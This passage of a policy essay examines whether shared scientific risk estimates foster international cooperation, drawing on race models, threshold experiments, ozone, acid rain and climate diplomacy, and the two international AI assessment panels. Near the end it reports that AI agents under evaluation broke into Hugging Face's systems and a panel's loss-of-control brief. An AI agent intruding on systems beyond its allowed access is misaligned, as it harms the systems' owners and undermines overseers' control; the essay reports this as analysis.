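Publicity can be safer than secrecy in this model. If the enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, but AI developers could hardly return to that condition.

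Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and varied how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When capabilities become public, rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. Publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, because otherwise the first effect outweighs the second.

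Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The opposite happened in space, where President Eisenhower put little emphasis on the speed of the US satellite programme until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957 and revealed how well it was doing. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but do not test the model.

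In both models, the players already know how much danger lower safety brings. The harmful information is about who is ahead, so neither result is an argument against a shared risk estimate in itself. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate in AI, because evidence that a system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this overlap. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Its rival believes the warning and sees that rushing ahead would be riskier. But such evidence turns up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also infers that the laboratory may have made progress worth chasing. In the earlier example, one announcement raises both *q* and *A*. If the news about progress is strong enough, the rival will sometimes speed up while fully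 accepting the warning.

Developers do react to such news. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding does not conclude that laboratories should stay silent. If a laboratory publishes warnings only to reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its willingness to accept the competitive disadvantage implies that its warnings lower the overall risk. This inference can fail if someone pays laboratories to issue warnings.

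### Uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

The states in the worked example know the risk exactly, whereas real assessments give ranges. The best evidence that scientific uncertainty alone can destroy cooperation comes from Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions, and did not tell the students that the game was about climate change.

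Each player could buy chips for a common pool, up to ten costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost a large sum. Before deciding what to contribute, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Players proposed higher targets in these versions, but contributions averaged fewer than 80 chips, compared with more than 150 when the threshold was known.

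Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but contributing made sense for every possible loss, since a fair share of 15 chips cost €6 and the smallest possible loss was €10. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when governments are unsure whether the danger is large enough to justify acting, as when two states do not know whether *q* is 0.05 or 0.20.

Uncertainty about the threshold reduces the effect of each contribution. If the other nine players have put in 135 chips and the threshold is exactly 150, the tenth player's 15 chips prevent disaster. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that with a known threshold, "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the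 usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how narrow the range has to be for groups to cooperate, again with ten groups of ten in each version. Their theory predicted that cooperation would become possible when the range was no wider than 15.8 chips, the width at which an expensive chip is worth its price.

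| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six remaining groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three rows between them. That evidence supports the theory well. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, no group succeeded.

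The effect is weaker when people can adjust as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people at an Australian university play over ten rounds in groups of six, with ten groups per version. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. In one version, players knew the threshold was $120. In the other three, it could be anything from $0 to $240, and in two of these a surprise warning halfway through narrowed the range, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

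Groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the threshold, the average chance was 42% for groups that never received a warning, 38% after the wide warning and 61% after the narrow one. The improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant with so few groups, but the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, an average of $22 per player. Most of the others aimed for about $120 and accepted the remaining risk.

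The experimenters told all the players in a group the same range, and the players had good reason to believe it. Groups given a wide range still failed, even though their members shared the same risk estimate. An AI panel might similarly persuade every government that dangerous capabilities will appear somewhere within a wide range of computing power, and still leave each one tempted to go a little further. More precise estimates helped the players, but precision is much harder to supply than consensus. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold could never fall to near zero. AI may not have a sharp threshold at all, in which case the natural deterrent in these games would be missing.

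### Unequal players and anxious rivals

Other experiments fix the facts and vary something else. In *Inequality, communication and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues also had groups of six contribute over ten rounds towards a known target. If they missed it, they had a 50% chance of losing all their remaining money. In the unequal version, the computer made the choices for the first three rounds, taking the maximum from three players and nothing from the other three, who therefore entered the fourth round much richer.

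Inequality made groups less likely to reach the target, although everyone knew the target and the risk. When players could not communicate, the rich kept contributing much less than the poor. Success rose sharply when players could announce their intended contributions in rounds 4 and 7, because the rich could signal early that they would make up the difference. Successful groups tended to eliminate the inequality by the end. A distribution problem can therefore block an agreement among people who accept the same facts, but letting them announce their intentions can do a lot to solve it, even though this adds nothing to their scientific knowledge.

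*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which pairs of participants raced each other by repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe AI development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

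Participants chose unsafe development no less often at 60% than at 90%, the main comparison Fernández Domingos and Han had planned. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also encouraged unsafe choices. This fits the worked example, in which a state's best choice often depends more on its rival than on the exact risk. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond to a shared danger.

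### From students to states

Students who could lose €15 are a poor model for governments. The students decide alone and within an hour or so, while governments answer to voters, companies and armed forces and may negotiate for decades. Governments can also change the incentives by punishing free riders, for example with trade restrictions, whereas the players could only make promises they were free to break. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such restrictions where scientists cannot identify a clear threshold.

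The students' behavior is also a poor guide to how much states would cooperate. Self-interest should have led the players facing the widest range to contribute nothing, but they gave 77 chips on average, so governments that cared only about their own payoffs would have done even worse. In another way, the game was harder than real diplomacy, because players had no chance to respond when someone broke a pledge. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had pledged a fair share and then contributed far less.

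The experiments can isolate the effect of one change in incentives. Players in the different versions of the 2012 game had the same money and the same chance to communicate, and were drawn from the same pool of students. The drop from 18 successes in 20 to none in 20 is therefore hard to explain by anything except uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg also found that cautious players behaved no differently from bold ones, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the players' personalities. Officials facing similar incentives would probably be tempted to behave the same way.

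The experiments also leave out the part of the problem an assessment body exists to solve. The experimenter announced the odds, and no player had reason to think a rival had influenced them. But a government gets its odds from a panel whose members other governments may have nominated, and it can reject the panel's findings.

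## What scientific assessment did for agreements on ozone, acid rain and climate

Ozone depletion, acid rain and climate change are the environmental threats on which governments have the longest records of deciding whether to trust the experts. In each case scientists reached a consensus, governments signed agreements and the parties argued over who should pay, but the order differed. The order cannot prove what caused an agreement, but it can rule out some explanations. For example, a consensus reached after a treaty was signed cannot have been a condition for signing it.

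### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the science was still "speculative", according to Benedick, the chief US negotiator. He recalled in a 2001 address that each time scientists refined their computer models, they got different and often contradictory predictions. Measurements showed neither the predicted thinning of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes nor any of the predicted harm.

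Countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share information and opened the way to negotiations on controls, two months before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole appeared in print in 1985. Popular histories often credit the discovery with prompting international action. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes world leaders springing into action after it, though the same article notes that the convention came first. When the discovery was published, no one knew what had caused the hole. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson 2003) traces two alarming claims from 1985, one about extreme seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica and one about large losses worldwide, which scientists did not resolve until the year after the Montreal Protocol.

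The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In March 1988 the International Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists who had re-examined the measurements, reported that ozone had thinned over the northern middle latitudes and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Calls for a complete phase-out spread, and in 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the date to 1996.

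The sociologist Reiner Grundmann, in *Ozone and Climate* (2006), concluded that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus, since governments regulated CFCs under uncertainty but did much less about climate change despite a broad consensus. The order of events on ozone supports this for the first step, a 50% cut in CFCs, but also suggests that the later consensus helped turn that cut into a ban.

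Benedick himself drew a different lesson, calling an accepted common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". In 1984 US, West German, European and United Nations agencies began a joint research effort, and a three-volume international assessment followed in 1985. The two views can be reconciled, because governments in 1987 lacked proof but had a common account of what scientists knew and how uncertain it was. Benedick was defending a treaty he had helped to make, but he is more credible on the weakness of the evidence because he described it frankly.

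### Why ozone was affordable

Cutting CFCs made sense for the United States even if no other country did so. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties to how the United States judged its own interests, and says that a purely domestic cost-benefit analysis influenced its position on ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. This matches the case in the two-state example in which restraint is in a state's interest whatever its rival does.

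A 2012 post on Pielke's blog disputes Sunstein's account, which treats cost-benefit analysis as the lesson and President Reagan as the unlikely hero. Some of the American shift did come earlier, from consumers. Benedick describes how millions of them gave up CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, before the government regulated the sprays. US producers had therefore already lost a large market and had less to gain from resisting an international rule.

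British policy also suggests that interests mattered more than a general respect for science. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but later supported limits on greenhouse gases, which the United States generally opposed. Benedick says that in 1985 the British government stopped funding the British scientists who were finding ozone losses over Antarctica. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association funded them instead, although it also opposed controls, because its members wanted to know what to plan for.

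The protocol also required governments to base later decisions on expert assessments of the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics, which helped them find out how cheaply they could do without CFCs. Four panels reported in 1989, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 1989) prepared a summary for governments to use in reviewing the controls. Many members of the technology panel worked for companies that used CFCs, so they knew which uses had substitutes. Their findings mattered as much as the atmospheric science, because a government could accept that CFCs were dangerous and still think a ban unaffordable. New alternatives kept appearing. Benedick mentions a solvent for circuit boards that the telephone company AT&T developed with a Florida citrus grower.

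The Montreal Protocol also banned members from trading in CFCs with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this changed the incentives for countries that preferred to stay out, because once enough others had joined, staying out meant losing access to most of the market. The ban addressed an enforcement problem that more atmospheric research could not have solved.

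The other provision was a fund for developing countries, created at the 1990 meeting in London. India and China had objected to paying for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused, and both stayed out of the treaty until after that meeting. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if both joined. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the benefits of ending production were so large relative to the costs that rich countries could afford such payments. The industrial countries signed before the scientific proof arrived, and the settlement over costs came after it, in time to make the treaty nearly universal.

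### Acid rain: shared measurements and unequal damage

Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid. Since the late 1960s, Scandinavian scientists had blamed foreign emissions for killing fish in their lakes, and in 1977 a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development confirmed that large amounts of sulphur were crossing borders. In 1979 European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but required no specific emission cuts.

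Under the convention, a joint monitoring programme called EMEP measured pollution at stations across Europe and calculated how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. Governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain worked from these figures, which made it harder for polluting countries to deny where their emissions went but did not increase their willingness to reduce them.

West Germany opposed limits on sulphur emissions until 1982, when reports of dying forests alarmed the public. It then became one of the strongest supporters. The government changed its position because it believed the country was suffering serious damage, but the collapse of the forests that many Germans feared never came. In 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol and promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Governments chose 30% because it was a round number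 they could agree on, and did not base it on any estimate of what lakes and forests could tolerate. Britain and Poland refused to sign, although they had the same monitoring data as the countries that did.

In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta explained such differences by how much ecological damage a country suffers and how much it would have to spend on reducing emissions. They expected countries with severe damage and low costs to push for strict rules, and countries with little damage and high costs to resist them. Where both are high, governments have mixed motives. Where both are low, they should be willing to go along but have little reason to lead. Countries' positions on the Helsinki and Montreal protocols broadly fitted these predictions. Norway and Sweden, which had badly acidified lakes and relatively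 cheap ways to reduce their emissions, were among the leaders on acid rain. Britain resisted strict rules because it burned a lot of coal and the wind carried much of its sulphur away.

An assessment body can influence one of these two factors by showing a government damage it had not recognised, and a technology panel can sometimes influence the other. But an accurate assessment can also confirm that a country faces little damage. With better maps of sulphur deposition, for example, Britain could only have learned more precisely how much of its pollution fell on other countries.

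Evidence about damage abroad had some effect. In 1986, Britain announced that it would fit cleaning equipment at three large power stations, after research had persuaded the head of its state electricity board that British sulphur was harming Scandinavian waters. This was a modest step compared with the 30% cut Britain had rejected the year before.

Scientists had more influence on the next sulphur treaty, the 1994 Oslo Protocol. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria had built a computer model, RAINS, that combined each country's emissions, the cost of reducing them, how pollution travelled through the air and how much acid ecosystems could absorb. Negotiators could use it to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection across Europe. They settled on a scenario that would close 60% of the gap between existing sulphur deposition and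 what ecosystems could tolerate, and used the results to set a different target for each country.

RAINS helped governments divide the cuts, because it provided a basis for unequal targets that no single government had invented. But governments had to choose the 60% goal themselves, and several bargained for smaller cuts or later deadlines than the model's results implied. Britain accepted an 80% cut but had until 2010 to make it. British electricity companies were already switching from coal to gas, mainly for commercial reasons, which made the cut much cheaper than it would have been in 1985. As with ozone, the science and the costs changed at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed.

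### Climate: more certainty and looser commitments

If scientific consensus were enough, climate agreements should have become stronger as the evidence did. The table lists each of the IPCC's main assessments with the next major decision after it.

| IPCC assessment | Finding on human influence | Next major decision | How it divided the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will cause warming, but detecting it may take a decade or more | Framework Convention, 1992 | Rich countries should lead, without binding cuts |
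| 1995 | A "discernible human influence" on the climate | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding targets for industrial countries only |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | Marrakesh Accords, 2001 | Looser accounting rules for some countries |
| 2007 | Very likely | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Voluntary national pledges |
| 2013–14 | Extremely likely that humans were the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each country sets its own pledge |
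| 2021–23 | Human influence is unequivocal | First global stocktake, 2023 | A call to move away from fossil fuels, with no national shares |

The Kyoto Protocol, the only treaty on this list with binding national targets, followed one of the weakest findings. Disputes over its costs started before governments had finished negotiating it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or that set limits for industrial countries but not for developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the year of the IPCC's third assessment. He cited gaps in scientific knowledge, but also the cost and the exemption of China and India.

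The US withdrawal gave the remaining countries more bargaining power. The protocol could not take effect without Russia and, in practice, Japan. In the talks that followed, both won more generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. This fits Thompson's account of the later changes to Kyoto. He argues that general uncertainty, which affects every state, calls for rules that all can revise together, whereas uncertainty that affects particular states calls for exceptions. The forest credits looked like such exceptions, but they were not a response to new doubt about the climate.

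At Copenhagen in 2009, leaders accepted the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C but could not agree on how to divide the necessary cuts. Rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but governments left their own targets voluntary. Copenhagen was close to a direct test of whether a shared view of the danger is enough to produce agreement on dividing the cuts, and in that case it was not enough.

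The Paris Agreement succeeded partly because it let each country decide how much to cut. The countries review their collective progress every five years. Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment has been credited with informing the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. But the agreement has no mechanism for ensuring that the national pledges are enough to meet that goal.

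Paying reluctant countries to join is also harder for climate than it was for ozone. Legal Planet points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot make meaningful payments to wealthy emitters. With ozone, the countries most eager for a treaty could afford to compensate the others.

Climate science was arguably less useful to negotiators than ozone science in the 1990s. In 2001 Benedick thought the consequences of ozone loss had been "strikingly clear", while the timing, location and severity of climate damage remained very uncertain. Governments may need to know what will happen to their own country, and when, before they accept large costs. Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for disagreement now that the IPCC has published far more detailed findings on regional effects. In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit still ended without its usual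 overall decision, for only the second time. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reported that countries could not agree on a text that explicitly mentioned moving away from fossil fuels.

### Free riding or a fight over who pays

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argued that there is little evidence for the usual explanation of weak climate policy, which is free riding. A country free rides when it enjoys the benefits of other countries' emissions cuts while avoiding the cost of making its own. Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if this were the main obstacle, governments should act when others act and do little without a treaty that stops cheating. Instead, governments have adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, and with or without such a treaty.

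Aklin and Mildenberger thought that conflicts within each country over costs and benefits explained the record better. A coal company and its workers lose from a carbon tax, while a wind turbine manufacturer gains, and policy depends on which side has more political power. These domestic conflicts can also create distribution problems between states, because a government with a powerful coal industry will fight for an agreement that spares coal.

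Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that neither of the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested follows from standard models of collective action. In a simple model of this kind, each country cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the domestic damage it would prevent. Countries therefore make some cuts even without a treaty, but too few, because they ignore the benefits to other countries. They also have no reason to match one another's cuts. The behaviour Aklin and Mildenberger observed is therefore compatible with free riding.

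Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg have the better argument on the narrow point of what the models imply. But if free riding is compatible with nearly any pattern of policy, observing policies will not show how important it is. Aklin and Mildenberger had conceded that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

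Surveys give some evidence about motives. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) asked people in the United States and 25 other countries whether their country should limit its use of fossil fuels only if others did. It found little support for this, and more for linking climate to other issues, for example through economic sanctions on polluters. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reported similar results from three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, where a foreign government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy only if it was unconditional. But voters do not negotiate treaties, and a finance ministry may care more than voters do about what competitors are paying.

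Data on governments' pledges are harder to interpret. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares the cuts that other countries have promised under the Paris Agreement with those promised by the United States, and finds a ratio between 2.5 and 10.8. Other countries together emit roughly seven times as much as the United States, so the lower figure would mean that they promised proportionally less. The ratio also cannot show whether American pledges caused the others. A country's climate policy could plausibly encourage both free riding and imitation. In a model by Melnick, it makes further cuts less valuable to other countries, but also signals to them that a green economy is popular and can succeed.

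Which side is right matters less for an assessment body, because another report on the danger would not be enough in either case. Stopping free riding requires enforcement, and resolving domestic conflict requires compensating or outvoting the losers. But the domestic explanation raises the possibility that scientific disagreement sometimes results from the dispute over costs. Fossil-fuel companies that stood to lose from regulation spent years promoting doubt about climate science. A panel that answers such doubts removes a useful excuse for resisting regulation, but the companies still stand to lose from it.

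### When consensus made a difference

Of the three cases, ozone between 1988 and 1990 comes closest to showing that scientific uncertainty was what blocked agreement. Industrial countries had agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and soon after new evidence arrived, they agreed to eliminate them. But this applies only to those countries and that step. India and China had access to the same evidence and still wanted money before they would join. The obstacle to an agreement can therefore differ between countries and change as negotiations advance.

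Even for the industrial countries, more than the evidence had changed. Companies were also developing substitutes, partly because the 1987 treaty had guaranteed a market for them. Without the substitutes, the Trends Panel's findings might have led to much more argument and a much weaker treaty. The best reading of the three cases is that a strong consensus leads to strict rules when compliance is cheap or when someone compensates the countries that lose. When compliance is more expensive, consensus can still achieve less ambitious things, such as setting the temperature goal at Paris.

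Governments did not need full scientific consensus to reach a first agreement on ozone or acid rain, but those that acted all had a plausible account of the danger and some common data. The cases cannot show that even these were necessary, because they include no treaty that governments reached without them.

Ozone, acid rain and climate change are also a poor sample, because they are famous for having been both assessed by scientists and negotiated over by governments. The sample leaves out problems on which everyone accepted the science but nobody negotiated, and assessments that governments ignored from the start. Ozone also differs from climate change in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one difference. For example, a small number of companies made CFCs, while fossil fuels are used throughout the economy. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein in 2008, objected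 that the comparison played down significant differences between the two problems.

Treaties can also look more effective than they are. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that early reductions in CFC emissions were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. If so, the original Montreal Protocol partly recorded decisions that governments had already made, and the science may have had its effect more through those decisions than through the negotiations.

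None of the three cases involved much military rivalry. A country that kept making CFCs after its neighbours stopped might sell more refrigerators, but it would not gain a decisive advantage over them. States that fear losing such an advantage in AI have a reason to resist agreement, and that reason was almost absent in these three cases. Success on ozone is therefore a weak guide to what shared science could do for AI.

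### The IPCC's timetable as a bargaining issue

Governments saw from the beginning that an assessment body could affect their interests. Benedick proposed a formal international body on climate change in the summer of 1987, hoping a larger and more diverse group of scientists would be more credible. Some Reagan administration officials who had tried to remove him as ozone negotiator supported the idea because they thought it would give governments more control over the science. Some environmentalists opposed it for the same reason. In 2001, Benedick thought the scientists had kept their independence.

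The dispute over the IPCC's next reports is a harder test because it is about when governments will receive the findings. Governments took between seven months and just under two years to agree on a timetable in the first six assessment cycles, but in the current cycle they have failed to agree for more than three years. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reported that, at the 2025 meeting in Lima, the delegation from Antigua and Barbuda said timetables are normally a procedural matter, "not negotiated by governments".

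Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four options in October 2026. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets them out. The second global stocktake ends in November 2028.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
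| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

All four options would deliver the physical science in time. The disagreement is over when to deliver the reports on damage and on how to reduce emissions, which bear most directly on what countries should do and what it will cost. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had used the last mitigation report during the first stocktake to show that national pledges were far too weak and that action was relatively cheap. A government that expects similar pressure in 2028 has a reason to prefer delivery in 2029.

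Supporters of a slower schedule also object to "politicising" the science by tying it to the stocktake. Their concern about participation is real. Some members with limited resources stayed away from the Bangkok meeting in March 2026 when the timetable was missing from its provisional agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But a compromise with longer review periods had already failed in Lima. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, sees both clear obstruction by some countries and legitimate concerns about inclusion. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia says the countries resisting the earlier dates are similar to those that have slowed UN negotiations on cutting emissions.

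The dispute has also begun to affect the assessment itself. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, calling the IPCC's announcement of December's budget deal "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". Governments will discuss the timetable again in Singapore in March.

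Publishing the reports earlier would not necessarily produce a stronger agreement. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, expects it to increase the pressure on governments without changing their "fundamental calculations of interest". The governments fighting over the dates evidently think this pressure matters, whether they want it or not.

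## How the two AI panels produce a shared assessment

Scientists write and publish both AI assessments on their own authority. Governments do not vote on the text or the release date, so they cannot delay either assessment as they have delayed the IPCC's next reports. The scientists still depend on others for evidence, and AI companies can withhold much of it.

### The International AI Safety Report

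After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner in computing, to chair a report on the science of advanced AI for the countries that had attended. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures for producing it the following February. The report was meant to build a shared, up-to-date understanding of AI safety from syntheses of the scientific literature. The process was to be open, except where government confidentiality or security classification prevented it.

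The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full report to January 2025. The writers added two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The second edition appeared in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed to it (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks.

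Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of a panel that advises the chair. The writers have full discretion over the content, so a government can object through its nominee but cannot delete a sentence.

### The UN panel

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, and adopted the panel's terms by consensus in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, requires two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The panel writes a yearly report that must not prescribe policy, and presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

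According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join its AI panel. The Secretary-General picked 40, weighing expertise, region, gender and government nominations. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, over the objections of the United States. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members. All serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Four work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

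The UN panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs, so Bengio leads both assessments. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. When the two reports agree, they have therefore not reached the same conclusion independently.

At that June meeting, the co-chairs described how the panel works (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, an automatic transcript). Seven working groups covered subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. The whole panel met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. Any member could challenge the wording and, at the end, either approve the report or record a dissent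 in it, but nobody could veto it. No one dissented. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", warning that agreement among 40 scientists pushes a text towards the centre.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting. The report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It also lists questions the panel cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

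The first brief followed on 21 September. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions for losing control of AI had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released the brief unedited to have it ready when world leaders gathered in New York.

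The table compares the two bodies with the IPCC.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | Governments elect a Bureau, which picks authors from nominees | The UK government chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and the writers | The panel's members |
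| How often does it report? | A full assessment every six to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs in between |
| What does it leave out? | Policy recommendations | Policy recommendations and AI that is not general-purpose | Policy recommendations and military AI |

### A text that no government has approved

Governments argued over how independent the UN panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating experts. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. His account comes from one side of the dispute and does not explain the bloc's reasons. One plausible reason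 is that a government with few AI experts of its own has no other way to ensure that a global assessment covers its concerns. Both sides agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) tried to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that a committee of experts draft the yearly report and a separate advisory council review it and add footnotes. The UN did not adopt this design, and the UN panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's plenary of governments.

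Leaving out government approval saved a great deal of time and protected the content. The preliminary report puts the US share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%, and warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". In an IPCC-style approval session, either country could have held up that passage until the authors softened it.

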